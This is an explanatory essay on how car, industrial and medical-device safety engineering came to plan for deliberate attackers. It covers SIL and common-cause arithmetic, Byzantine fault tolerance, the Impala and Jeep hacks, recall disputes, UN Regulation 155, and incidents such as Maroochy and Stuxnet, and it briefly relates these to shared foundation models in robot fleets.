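# How Car, Industrial and Medical Device Safety Engineering Came to Plan for Attackers, and What That Suggests for AI-Driven Robots

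## What does safety engineering assume about failure, and what does an attacker change?

Safety engineering aims to keep machines from hurting people. Safety engineers who work on cars, chemical plants, railways, medical devices and industrial robots use similar methods. They search a design for ways it could do harm, estimate how likely and how severe each would be, and add protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. For most of the field's history, they planned for parts that wear out and people who make mistakes. Between about 2000 and 2026, carmakers, plant operators and medical device makers each came to plan also for someone who makes a machine fail on purpose. Firms that build robots around large AI models now have to decide how much of that experience applies to them.

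English distinguishes safety from security. In *Functional Safety and Industry 4.0*, Meany, a safety specialist at a chip maker, defines safety as preventing harm from unintentional actions and security as preventing harm from intentional ones. Many languages use one word for both, as Chinese does with *anquan*. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes splitting the term in technical writing, describes safety engineers as typically concerned with how defects, disturbances, operating errors and foreseeable misuse lead to a hazardous state. They do not usually ask whether an attacker exists.

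An accident may look the same whether an attacker or chance caused it. *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. An attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can produce the same misreading, and then the same collision. The two causes differ in how often engineers should expect the misreading, and in whether past experience helps them estimate that.

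### How engineers put a number on failure

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. A typical example is a chemical plant's safety instrumented system, a separate controller that reads pressure sensors and closes valves when the process becomes dangerous. Until the 1980s, engineers built the logic of such systems from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many doubted that software belonged in these systems, because a software fault could stay hidden for years until a particular operating condition triggered it. Lundteigen (2026) recounts this dispute in the university text *Functional Safety*, along with the industry effort that followed and led to the international standard IEC 61508 in 1998. Standards derived from it include ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61511 for process plants.

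These standards divide failures by cause. A random hardware failure is a breakdown caused by wear, such as corrosion or fatigue, or by chance. Records from thousands of pressure sensors yield a failure rate, though nobody can predict when a particular sensor will fail. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or software, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. For example, a smoke detector installed in the wrong place may never detect smoke, even though nothing in it is broken (Lundteigen, 2026, *Reliability and Safety Analysis*). Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. For that reason, *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) rules out deducing software reliability from methods that cover only random failures.

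Engineers can estimate the probability of random failures with simple arithmetic. A shutdown valve, for example, stands open for months, and if it seizes, nobody notices until the next test or the day the plant needs it. The relevant measure is therefore its average probability of failure on demand. If hidden dangerous faults arise at a constant rate λ and technicians test the valve every T hours, a fault goes undetected for T/2 hours on average, so the probability is about λT/2. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop from an industry group, uses a rate of 2.1 faults per million hours for a valve with its actuator. With a yearly test, the probability is 0.0000021 × 8,760 / 2, or 0.0092, which is about one failure in 109 demands.

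A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliable a safety function must be. SIL 1 allows a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 3 allows between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Multiplying this probability by how often the function is needed gives the rate of accidents. If a plant needs its shutdown once a year and the shutdown fails once in 200 demands, an accident happens once in 200 years on average.

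Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, say these ranges apply to random hardware failures. To guard against systematic failures, the standards prescribe ways of working, such as design reviews by people who must be more independent at higher SILs. This split leaves a gap even without an attacker. Pike, Sharp and colleagues (2015), in *Securing the Automobile*, point out that engineers who calculate failure probabilities in a hazard analysis (a structured search for ways a system can cause harm) assume the software has no faults.

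### Two valves and a shared cause

A single valve that fails once in 100 demands falls far short of SIL 3. The standard remedy is redundancy, which here means putting a second valve in the same pipe so that either one can stop the flow. If the two valves fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 demands, which is the best figure in the SIL 3 range.

Failures are seldom fully independent. Two valves may both fail to close because the designer gave both the same undersized actuator. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and they usually model it by splitting each component's failures into a fraction β with a shared cause and a remainder without one. If β is 10% and each valve fails on 1% of demands, the shared cause makes both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The independent failures, with probability 0.009 for each valve, coincide with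 probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or once in about 925 demands. That is almost eleven times the probability calculated by assuming full independence, and it puts the pair just outside SIL 3. More than nine-tenths of the total comes from the shared cause, so better valves of the same type would help less than using two different types.

The full formula in IEC 61508, which also accounts for repair times and how hidden faults accumulate between tests, gives a similar result. Using its own valve data and a β of 10%, the 61508 Association calculates 0.00105 for a redundant pair.

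In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures into dependent and independent ones. They recommended β values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 data handbook. For shutdown valves, the value rose from 5% to 12%. The counts behind these values are small and varied a great deal between installations, but the new values were higher for every type of equipment. Engineers had been overestimating the protection that redundancy gives, even against failures that involve no attacker.

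An attacker is a person or group that deliberately tries to make a system fail or misbehave. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. If the same software controls both valves, an attacker who uses one exploit against that software defeats both valves every time.

| What links the two channels | Probability that both fail | Once in about |
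|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full independence) | 0.0001 | 10,000 demands |
| 5% of failures have a shared cause | 0.00059 | 1,700 demands |
| 10% shared | 0.00108 | 925 demands |
| 12% shared | 0.00128 | 780 demands |
| One exploit works on both, and someone uses it | 1 | every attack |

The last row isn't on the same scale as the rows above it, because it gives the result of an attacker's decision rather than the probability that failures coincide by chance. A third identical channel would improve every figure above the last row but leave that one at 1. This is why plant engineers were so disturbed when attackers' code was found in a triple-redundant safety controller in 2017.

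Lundteigen lists the features that let one cause affect several devices: identical components, a shared environment, common procedures or maintenance staff, and similar software logic. Engineers compiled such lists to estimate β, but an attacker could use them to plan an attack.

### What wear and chance do not do

Every engineered system depends on its surroundings satisfying certain assumptions. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) describes security engineering as essentially about surroundings that actively work to break those assumptions. For a protection system, one of the first to fail is the assumption about timing. Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure is valid only if the demand and the failure are independent. Corrosion, for example, proceeds regardless of when the pressure will rise. But an attacker who has reached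 the plant's controls can disable the shutdown, wait for a night with few staff, and then raise the pressure, and so can choose when the once-in-200-years event happens.

An attacker can also trigger the same fault repeatedly. Engineers can't make software perfect, so they accept faults that ordinary use almost never triggers. Perrow (2008), in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, observes that faulty code is common but usually goes unexercised unless a malicious hacker discovers it. Meany gives the example of a program that is 99.99% free of bugs, which will normally cause no safety problem, but a hacker will try to make the remaining 0.01% come up every time. In the standards' terms, the attacker creates the conditions under which a systematic failure recurs.

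Unlike rust, attackers respond to a defence by looking for a way around it, and they may even use the defence itself. The usual safe response to an unexpected event is to shut the machine down, and Meany notes that attackers can trigger a shutdown deliberately to stop production. Security measures can also undermine safety. A password that keeps strangers out of a safety controller may also lock out a frightened operator who has mistyped it three times. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020), which compares how engineers argue for safety and for security, concludes that an intelligent adversary makes outcomes much harder to predict and that a security argument has to withstand faster change.

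An attacker can also cause failures on a much larger scale. If a software flaw causes trouble by chance once in 100 million hours of driving, a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day will have about one incident every hundred days. That gives the maker time to notice a pattern and recall the model. An attacker who can reach all the cars by radio may produce a million incidents in one evening. The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the term "class break" for a vulnerability that breaks an entire class of systems at once. Schneier (2016) explains in *Class Breaks* that one clever person has to work out the attack, after which software can carry it out against everything of the same type. He forecast that driverless cars would be much safer than cars with human drivers, "until suddenly they're not". Meany made a similar point about factories. Hackers once had to break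 into them one at a time, but when many plants depend on the same cloud provider, a break-in there could bring down all of them.

The contrast is less sharp for systematic failures, because their causes are also present in every copy of a product. Pike and colleagues make a calculation similar to the one above, but without an attacker. They show that when the very small probability of a software flaw is multiplied by the number of cars in a fleet and the lifetime hours of each car, a catastrophe somewhere in the fleet can become more likely than not. An attacker can make such failures happen close together instead of spread out over years.

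### Why the probability of attack is not in the data sheet

A maker can publish a failure rate for a pressure sensor because the rate depends mainly on the sensor and on conditions the maker can specify. Maintenance, heat and vibration all change the rate, but slowly, so last year's records help predict next year's failures.

The probability of an attack depends on who would gain from it, what they know, what the tools cost, and what the device connects to. It is different for the same pump controller in a brewery and in a weapons plant. Engineers record these factors in a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. Attack rates can be estimated when attacks are frequent, as insurers do for burglary. Attacks on safety systems are too rare and too varied for that, and attackers change their methods.

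Publishing a method of attack can make an attack more likely without changing the device. Suppose a researcher finds a way to switch off a valve controller remotely and posts working code. The controller still has the same parts, software and failure rate. But before the code was posted, perhaps one person in the world could carry out the attack, and by the next day anyone who can run a program may be able to, because using the code doesn't take the skill needed to write it. No inspection of the controller would have revealed this jump in probability. The probability may drop again when the maker issues a repair, though only for owners who install it. Under coordinated disclosure, a custom that developed in response to this problem, the finder tells the maker first and publishes after an agreed time, so that the maker has a chance to prepare a repair before others learn of the attack.

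Security engineers tend to grade protection by the kind of attacker it should stop. IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, has four security levels that range from protection against casual misuse to protection against attackers with the resources of a state. There are also four safety integrity levels (SILs), but Meany warns that the two scales don't map directly onto each other. A valve can be reliable enough for SIL 3 and still be accessible to anyone on the network. To compare individual threats, carmakers and others later adopted threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), in which engineers rate how feasible an attack is and how much harm it would do.

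### Byzantine faults, or how much of this was new

An engineer of fault-tolerant computers might reply that none of this should have been surprising. Designers of aircraft and missile-defence systems had long used several processors to compute the same result and then vote on it, and they had generally assumed that three were enough to tolerate one faulty processor. In 1980 Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that assumption false in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Three processors are enough if the faulty one stops responding or gives the others the same wrong answer, but not if it gives them different answers.

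Two years later, Lamport, Shostak and Pease gave the problem its lasting name in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. The paper describes the processors as generals around a besieged city who can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. All loyal generals must settle on the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the commander's order. In an example with a commander and two lieutenants, Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander but hears from Lieutenant 2 that the order was "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, because the messages are the same in both cases. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to obey the order it received from the commander. So if the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant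 attacks while the other retreats.

Adding a fourth general solves this. Each lieutenant passes the order on to the other two and acts on the majority of what he receives, so a single liar can no longer make the loyal generals follow different orders. Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, unless the generals' messages carry signatures that nobody can forge.

The case for continuity between safety and security is that the proof allows the traitors to do anything, so a design that survives every possible behaviour of a faulty part also survives malicious behaviour. Pike and colleagues present security as in many respects an extreme form of safety, writing that "a sufficiently improbable fault is indistinguishable from a malicious attacker". Their example is the CAN bus, the shared wiring over which a car's computers exchange messages. Any computer on the bus can block the others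 by transmitting constantly. The effect on the brakes is the same whether a loose contact or an intruder is responsible, and a bus with strong enough fault tolerance would give some protection against both.

This is a good argument, and researchers have developed it extensively. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) aimed to protect internet services against attackers with the same mathematics. They built a file service out of several replicas that gives correct answers as long as fewer than a third of them are faulty, even when an adversary coordinates the faulty replicas and delays messages between the healthy ones. It ran only 3% slower than an ordinary file service. They also found that some earlier designs were vulnerable because they relied on messages arriving within a known time. An attacker could slow down a healthy machine until the others classified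 it as faulty and expelled it.

The theorem covers any behaviour by up to a third of the machines and guarantees nothing beyond that. Engineers justify the limit with the same assumption they made about the two valves, that machines fail one at a time for separate reasons, so a third of them will almost never be faulty together. But if every machine runs the same code, an attacker can compromise them all with one exploit. Castro and Liskov assume independent failures, and write that for this to hold under attack, each machine should run different implementations of the service and the operating system and have its own administrator and root password. Few makers of cars or pumps could afford such variety, and it may not be enough. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog review of their paper under the same title, notes that programmers who write separate versions of a program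 tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places.

In 1982, Lamport and colleagues proposed a very simple signature for guarding against random malfunction. The sender multiplies the message by a secret odd number and keeps the remainder after division by a large power of two. A broken processor would produce the right result only by luck. For protection against "malicious intelligence", they refer the reader to cryptography. The simple signature would not stop an attacker, because anyone who intercepts a message with an odd numerical value and its signature can calculate the secret number and sign anything. Agreement among processors also doesn't guarantee that a value is correct. If a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless value, the processors will all use it, and they would do the same with a forged one.

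Byzantine fault tolerance gave engineers a way to design for arbitrary behaviour. Its proofs still stand, but they assume rather than show that only a few components will misbehave at once. That assumption is hard to defend for many modern products, including embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. Many such robots depend on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. One kind, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements. Feng and colleagues describe whole fleets of robots connected to shared foundation models and receiving new software over the network. Castro and Liskov wanted different software on every machine, but every robot in such a fleet uses the same model. The robots' cameras, bodies and surroundings still differ,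 so an input that misleads one robot will not necessarily mislead the next, but the designers did not introduce those differences as a defence.

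## How did carmakers come to treat hacking as a safety defect?

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, came out in November 2011. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics, so in its hazard analysis, engineers rate how badly a malfunction could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how well the driver could stay in control. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, which serves the same purpose as a SIL.

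An attacker makes the ratings for situation and control unreliable. Losing power on a motorway is most dangerous with a lorry close behind. Engineers can reasonably argue that few random faults will occur at such a moment, but an attacker who can see the car's speed and position can wait for one. A driver whose engine dies can normally still brake, but an attacker may be able to disable the brakes as well. The first edition did not ask engineers to consider such attacks, although researchers had shown a few months before it appeared that they could take over an ordinary family car by phoning it.

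### A phone call to a Chevrolet

Researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Washington tested what an attacker could do who already had access to a car's internal network (Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, 2010). From almost any of the electronic control units, the small computers that run a car's functions, they could override the safety-critical ones. They could control the engine and apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did. In a news release from the UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering (2010), the team advised owners not to be "overly concerned", because it knew of nobody attacking cars, but described the work as a wake-up call.

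Critics replied that anyone who can plug a device into a car can also cut its brake lines. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), accepted this criticism and looked for ways an attacker could break in without touching the car. They tested two moderately priced sedans of the same model, of which the maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 that year, so that their results would not depend on one odd vehicle. Every route in the table gave them complete control of the car's electronics. They rated each route by whether anyone would notice, how many cars it could reach and how much work it took to develop.

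| Way in | Would the driver or mechanic notice? | Scale | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device plugged in by hand (the 2010 work) | Yes | Small | Low |
| CD that replaces the player's software | Yes | Small | Medium |
| Doctored song file on a CD | Only as a faulty CD | Medium | Medium to high |
| Workshop diagnostic tool, one car at a time | No | Small | Low |
| The same tool, infected so that it spreads to others | No | Viral | Low |
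| Bluetooth, through the driver's infected phone | No | Large | Low to medium |
| Bluetooth, from a transmitter near the car | No | Small | Low to medium |
| Phone call to the car | No | Large | Medium to high |

The phone route existed because of a safety feature that let the car call for help after a crash. The carmaker had chosen the voice network because it covered more places than the data network. The researchers took over the car through the same connection, once by playing a recording into an office telephone.

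Some of these routes are more dangerous than they look because an attacker can try many cars. Getting in over Bluetooth from nearby took about ten hours per car on average. But Checkoway and colleagues calculated that if a thousand cars left a garage in a day, an attacker working on all of them at once could expect to get into the first within a minute. They also sent a single command over the internet to two compromised cars more than 1,000 miles apart, and both responded together with a chime, which the researchers had chosen for safety.

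The researchers regarded talk of terrorists disabling thousands of brakes as highly speculative. They thought theft and spying were more likely motives, so they tested attacks of those kinds too. They unlocked and started a car remotely so that an unskilled accomplice could drive it, recorded conversations in the cabin, and made the car send its location.

### The seams between suppliers

Checkoway and colleagues recommended repairs that were standard practice on desktop computers, and wrote that "none of these ideas are new or innovative". They asked why carmakers had not adopted them. One reason was that attackers had shown little interest in cars. Before cars had phone connections, anyone close enough to alter the software could also damage the car physically. Makers of personal computers had been in a similar position before the internet, and had neglected security until attacks forced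 them to deal with it.

The researchers found another reason in the location of the flaws, nearly all of which lay where code written by different organisations met. For example, a supplier's software for turning sounds on the phone line into data could handle messages of up to 1,024 bytes, but whoever wrote the code connecting it to the rest of the unit had assumed that no message would exceed about 100. Genuine commands were apparently always shorter than that, so normal driving would not have revealed the mistake. The CD player had a hidden update function that seems to have been left over from its supplier's older code without the carmaker knowing.

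Carmakers bought software the way they bought mechanical parts, by writing a specification and contracting for a finished component. Often they couldn't see the source code, because suppliers treated it as their main competitive advantage. Each supplier tested its own unit against the specification, and the carmaker had no good way to check the units together. This approach worked reasonably well for brackets and pumps. But a software specification mostly lists what a component must do, so testing against it can miss other things an attacker could make the component do.

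### General Motors, 2010 to 2015

The teams did not publicly name the car or publish working code. In spring 2010 they reported their findings to its maker, General Motors (GM), and to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. WIRED reported in September 2015 that the disclosure had led to no recall. It identified the car as a 2009 Chevrolet Impala and the vulnerable part as the computer for OnStar, GM's in-car phone and emergency service.

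GM corrected the flaws in later versions of OnStar, but the cars it had already sold were still vulnerable. Checkoway estimated that several million of them were on the road. In 2011 GM had its phone carrier, Verizon, block these cars from connecting to any server except GM's own. The researchers soon found that the block failed about once in every ten or twelve times they restarted the Impala, for reasons they never fully understood. A brake component that worked nine times out of ten would at least help most drivers, but a block that fails this often gives much less protection because an attacker can dial thousands of cars and target the ones where it has failed.

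GM adjusted the block, but the researchers took over the Impala again for a public television documentary in 2012 and for *60 Minutes* in late 2014, with masking tape over the car's logos. Between November 2014 and early 2015, GM finally sent corrected software to millions of cars through the phone network, an "over-the-air" update that required no visit to a workshop. This surprised the researchers, who had believed that a dealer would have to repair each car. Jeff Massimilla, GM's chief product cybersecurity officer, told WIRED that the company had found a way to do it on a system "not necessarily designed to do so".

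Massimilla explained the delay of almost five years by saying that GM's organisation "was not structured optimally" to deal with the problem in 2010. He contrasted this with July 2015, when GM repaired a flaw in its iPhone app within two days. Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego team, largely agreed, saying that carmakers at the time lacked abilities that software companies took for granted. *Another Reason GM May Have Come Around to CISA*, a post on the blog emptywheel, adds a less flattering explanation. In November 2014 GM was in a crisis over its late recall of faulty ignition switches, and it knew that *60 Minutes* was about to show the Impala. The post has no evidence from inside the company, but the timing fits, and lack of ability and lack of pressure may both have contributed to the delay.

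Savage had seen no sign that anyone else found the attack during those years, though he conceded that a state could have used it unnoticed.

### A Jeep on Interstate 64

In 2013, Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive used laptops wired to the cars to jerk the steering wheel of a Toyota Prius and disable the brakes of a Ford Escape (WFIT, 2015). Their work met the same objection as the university teams' work, so they looked for a way to attack cars remotely. They also drew a lesson from the secrecy around the Impala. Miller told WIRED that the academics' work "didn't have the impact we wanted to have".

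Their next demonstration was public, and they identified the car. While the WIRED journalist Andy Greenberg drove a Jeep Cherokee on Interstate 64 near St. Louis, they cut the transmission from miles away. Fortune (2015) described a lorry bearing down on the slow-moving Jeep. Later they disabled the brakes, and the car slid into a ditch. Greenberg wrote, in an article quoted by beSpacific, that at that point they could disable the brakes only at lower speeds and steer the Jeep only when it was in reverse, though accounts of the case often list steering among the things they controlled.

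Jeep's maker had known of the underlying flaw for a year and a half. According to the chronology that FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, filed with NHTSA, outside testers found it in January 2014. The radio, a touch-screen unit supplied by Harman, had a communications port unintentionally left open, so it accepted commands from strangers. FCA US began putting corrected software into new cars in July 2014, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait until July 2015 for a fix. GM had also fixed its next generation before the cars already on the road.

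FCA US originally intended to treat the matter as a product improvement. On 16 July 2015, it released an update that owners could install from a USB drive or have a dealer install. On 20 July, NHTSA received a report of Miller and Valasek's work. On 21 July, WIRED published its article and NHTSA asked for a safety recall. On 22 and 23 July, the phone carrier Sprint closed the port on its side of the network, which shut out long-distance attackers without any action by owners. FCA US then announced a recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

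Updating the cars took far longer than blocking the connection. FCA US mailed owners a USB drive. *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 537,305 vehicles, or 38%, as dealt with by the October 2015 report, 68% three months later, and almost 99% by July 2017. About 19,000 vehicles still did not count as remedied, some because the company could not reach the owner or the car had been scrapped, stolen or exported.

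### Is a vulnerability a defect?

FCA US recalled the cars but denied that they had a safety defect. Its internal committee decided on 23 July 2015 that the vulnerability did not meet the legal definition, but that the company would conduct the recall out of "an abundance of caution". The company pointed out that there had been no accidents, injuries, complaints or warranty claims. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015) adds that using the flaw had required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code.

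Those checks make sense for a part that wears out. If a weld is weak, some cars will break and their owners will complain. The recall form has a field for the estimated percentage of vehicles with the defect, which might be 2% for a bad batch of welds. FCA US entered 0. The open port was part of the design, so nearly every recalled car had the vulnerability, and 0 is correct only if the defect means the resulting harm. Miller and Valasek also needed time and skill to develop the first attack, but repeating it with finished code would take less of both.

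NHTSA rejected the company's position in writing when FCA US repeated it for a smaller recall of 7,810 Jeep Renegades. NHTSA's *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities* (2015) said that the statement had "no force or effect" on the duty to carry out the recall and that the agency disagreed with it. Owners of the first 1.4 million vehicles received FCA US's *Important Safety Recall*, a letter stating that the company had decided that a safety defect existed. US rules prescribe that sentence for recall letters, so it is weak evidence that the company had changed its mind.

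The regulator also wanted to know whether the recall had solved the problem. In September 2015, NHTSA (2015) demanded the company's penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, and any threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) from the cars' development. It asked whether the cars could detect an attack or record evidence of one. The answer affects how much weight to give the argument that nobody had reported an attack, because owners have little to report if their cars keep no trace of an intruder.

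The inquiry gave FCA US some support. NHTSA's closing summary, reproduced in *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*, lists 30 complaints or field reports of suspected hacking, 26 of them made after the magazine article. Most concerned features such as the radio or air conditioning, and NHTSA confirmed none of them. Investigators also checked cars from other makers that used Harman's units. CIO's *Feds say only Chryslers were vulnerable to hacks via radio* reports that Audi and Bentley had installed theirs with several layers of protection and separate communication zones. Carmakers using the same supplier could therefore have very different exposure to hacking, depending on how they installed the unit. NHTSA closed the case in January 2016, as SC Magazine (2016) reported.

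In the Jeep case, the US regulator NHTSA obtained a recall for a weakness that no criminal was known to have used. It had known about the Impala's weakness for five years without obtaining a similar recall.

### From guidebook to sales ban

In the week of the Jeep recall, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal had a bill before Congress that would have required carmakers to isolate software systems in vehicles and protect them against hacking (WTOP radio, *Analyst*, 2015). Congress never passed it. The United States has instead relied on recalls, voluntary guidance from NHTSA and information sharing between companies. About a decade after the industry founded its information-sharing centre, Auto-ISAC, NHTSA said in an address to the centre that more than 80 companies were participating.

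Standards committees had more success. In January 2016 the engineering society SAE International published J3061, a guidebook for vehicle cybersecurity. J3061 based its process on ISO 26262, with security work running alongside safety work from concept to production and beyond. This made the guidebook easier for safety engineers to follow, but it was only a recommendation.

The second edition of ISO 26262, published in 2018, kept the definition of functional safety, including the word "malfunctioning", and left the analysis of attacks to other documents. But it added a requirement that companies maintain effective communication between their safety and security teams.

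ISO/SAE 21434 was published in August 2021 and replaced J3061 as the main reference. *Connected and Exposed* (Hegyi and Erdődi, 2025), a comparison of 16 standards and regulations, describes it as the principal standard for managing security risk over a vehicle's whole life, from design to decommissioning. The standard makes the TARA a regular part of development and requires companies to keep watching for new vulnerabilities after selling a car. It also requires carmakers and suppliers to agree in advance on who does which security work, which addresses the weaknesses Checkoway and colleagues had found where one company's code met another's. The standard is voluntary, but customers often insist on it in contracts.

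UN Regulation 155 made these ideas legal requirements. In the European Union, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs official permission, called type approval, to sell a vehicle model. Under the regulation, the carmaker must first show an approval authority that it has a working security management system, meaning organised processes for finding, assessing and treating risks during development and after sale. It must then show that it applied these processes to the model. The companion Regulation 156 takes the same approach to software updates. In the EU, Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all newly produced vehicles since July 2024.

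From that date in 2024, models designed before the regulation also needed approval, and carmakers decided that some would not sell enough to justify the cost of new electronics. Porsche stopped selling the petrol-engined Macan and most versions of the 718 Boxster and Cayman in the EU, but kept selling them in other markets. Volkswagen dropped the Up, a small city car, and the Transporter 6.1 van. There were no publicly known attacks on these cars. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler had been able to argue that a working attack on 1.4 million vehicles was not a defect. By 2024, a carmaker could lose a market because it could not document how it had planned for attackers.

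### Cars in 2025 and 2026

Under Regulation 155, authorities mainly judge a company's processes. They can check that a maker has assessed the risks of a phone connection, but they can't examine every line of code behind it. Nobody can measure the regulation's success by counting attacks either, because so few were known before it. The supplier problem also remains. Hegyi and Erdődi find that only a few of the 16 documents, Regulations 155 and 156 among them, contain ways of holding suppliers to account. Even then, enforcement often depends on how much influence the carmaker has over the supplier.

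Many recent flaws are in carmakers' online systems rather than in the cars. Carmakers now let customers lock, locate or start their vehicles from a phone app, so the company's servers store vehicle data and can send commands to the cars. Hegyi and Erdődi describe how security researchers in 2022 used poorly protected interfaces at several manufacturers to retrieve location histories and personal data for thousands of vehicles. In late 2024, a leak at Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, exposed precise locations for about 800,000 electric cars. In January 2025, the researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described a flaw in a Subaru web portal for employees that let them track, unlock and start customers' cars.

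A carmaker could secure every computer in its vehicles and still lose control of the vehicles in this way, because the cars would be obeying genuine commands from its server. But the company can repair its own server without waiting for anyone to plug in a USB drive, and Subaru did so within a day. Regulation 155 already listed carmakers' servers among the things to protect, so the leak at Cariad was not due to a gap in the rules. The leak also resembles the surveillance that Checkoway and colleagues had thought more plausible than mass crashes.

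Other attacks need no access to the car's computers. Hegyi and Erdődi describe a 2020 experiment in which small stickers on a speed-limit sign caused a Tesla to accelerate towards 85 miles per hour in a 35 mph zone. The software was running as designed, and the attacker had changed only the camera's input.

Miller and Valasek gave a keynote talk, *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* (2025), in August 2025. The conference programme listed both as working at General Motors, whose Impala had stayed vulnerable for almost five years. In their abstract, they said the Jeep hack had shown how exposed connected cars were, and promised an account of the "trials and tribulations" of car security today. In an earlier interview with Tech Briefs, Valasek said he knew for certain that some companies were taking security more seriously, and that he thought the industry had realised "they're also software companies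 now too".

In his 2026 keynote *Research Only?*, Savage, whose team had started with the Impala, finds little evidence of attacks "in the wild" like those researchers had demonstrated over some fifteen years, which included several remote takeovers of unmodified cars. He looks for the reason in attackers' incentives. Crashing a stranger's car earns a criminal nothing, and there are easier ways to steal one. If that is right, drivers have been safe partly because attackers had little to gain from such attacks.

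## How did plant engineers come to expect attacks on safety systems?

A programmable controller is a rugged computer that runs equipment such as pumps, burners and conveyor belts. It reads its sensors, works through its program, sets its valves and motors, and starts again, usually many times a second. Engineers can change what it does by loading a new program from a workstation, whereas they had to rewire the relay panels that came before it.

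A safety instrumented system often uses similar hardware, but it acts only when the process becomes dangerous. In *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist, describes what an intruder could do to a heat-producing reactor. The intruder could overheat the reactor, overheat it so often that its materials wear out sooner than the safety analysis assumed, or stop the safety system from responding.

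Plant engineers long relied on isolation to keep intruders away from both systems. *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) gives the example of a disgruntled employee who wants to make a storage tank overflow. This would be fairly easy for anyone who knew the instruments and could reach them, so plants restrict access to them. As long as the controllers had no link to the outside world, fences and guards also kept outsiders from tampering with them.

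Plants gradually gave up this isolation. They connected controllers to office networks to collect production figures, and let contractors do maintenance remotely. Many managers did not notice how much had changed. *Cybersecurity in Your Safety DNA* (Boyes, 2012) reports that inspections of control systems often found forgotten modem connections, and that plant managers tended to think security meant protecting emails and office data, which was the IT department's job. There were exceptions, such as Dow Chemical, which had run a security programme since the 1990s.

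### From sewage pumps to power cuts

In early 2000, sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, began to fail. Pumps stopped when they should have run, and alarms did not reach the control centre. Technicians at first looked for faults in the equipment, which was new. Vitek Boden, a former employee of the firm that had installed it, was causing the failures by sending commands to the stations with a laptop and a radio. The council had rejected his application for a job. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel before police stopped his car that April.

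Maroochy showed that attackers could reach a control system even if it had no internet connection. Anyone who had the right radio and knew the commands could control the pumping stations. But engineers elsewhere could regard Boden as a special case, because he had learned the system while working on it.

They could also believe that the worst a hacker could do to heavy machinery was switch it off. In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory tested this for the US Department of Homeland Security on a 27-ton diesel generator. In the Aurora test, they used a few lines of software to alter the digital relay that was supposed to protect the generator. The machine shook, gave off smoke and was soon beyond repair. But the researchers had chosen the target and had the owner's permission, so the test did not show that anyone would try this on a working plant.

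Stuxnet led plant engineers to expect attacks on safety systems. Security researchers discovered this malicious program in 2010, after it had infected an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and altered the controllers of its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium. Boyes says over 100 centrifuges were damaged or destroyed, and other estimates run to about a thousand. The plant was "air-gapped", meaning that no cable or radio link joined its network to any other. The usual explanation is that staff plugged in an infected USB stick, but Ladkin offers this only as a supposition. Engineers who used an infected workstation to view a controller's program would not have seen Stuxnet's additions, because Stuxnet hid them, according to Nicolas Falliere of the security firm Symantec, whom Boyes quotes.

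Boyes concluded from Stuxnet that any control system was vulnerable, networked or not. That may be too strong, because few attackers could match the resources behind Stuxnet, and a manager at a dairy or a power company could reasonably doubt that a state would spend so much to attack the company.

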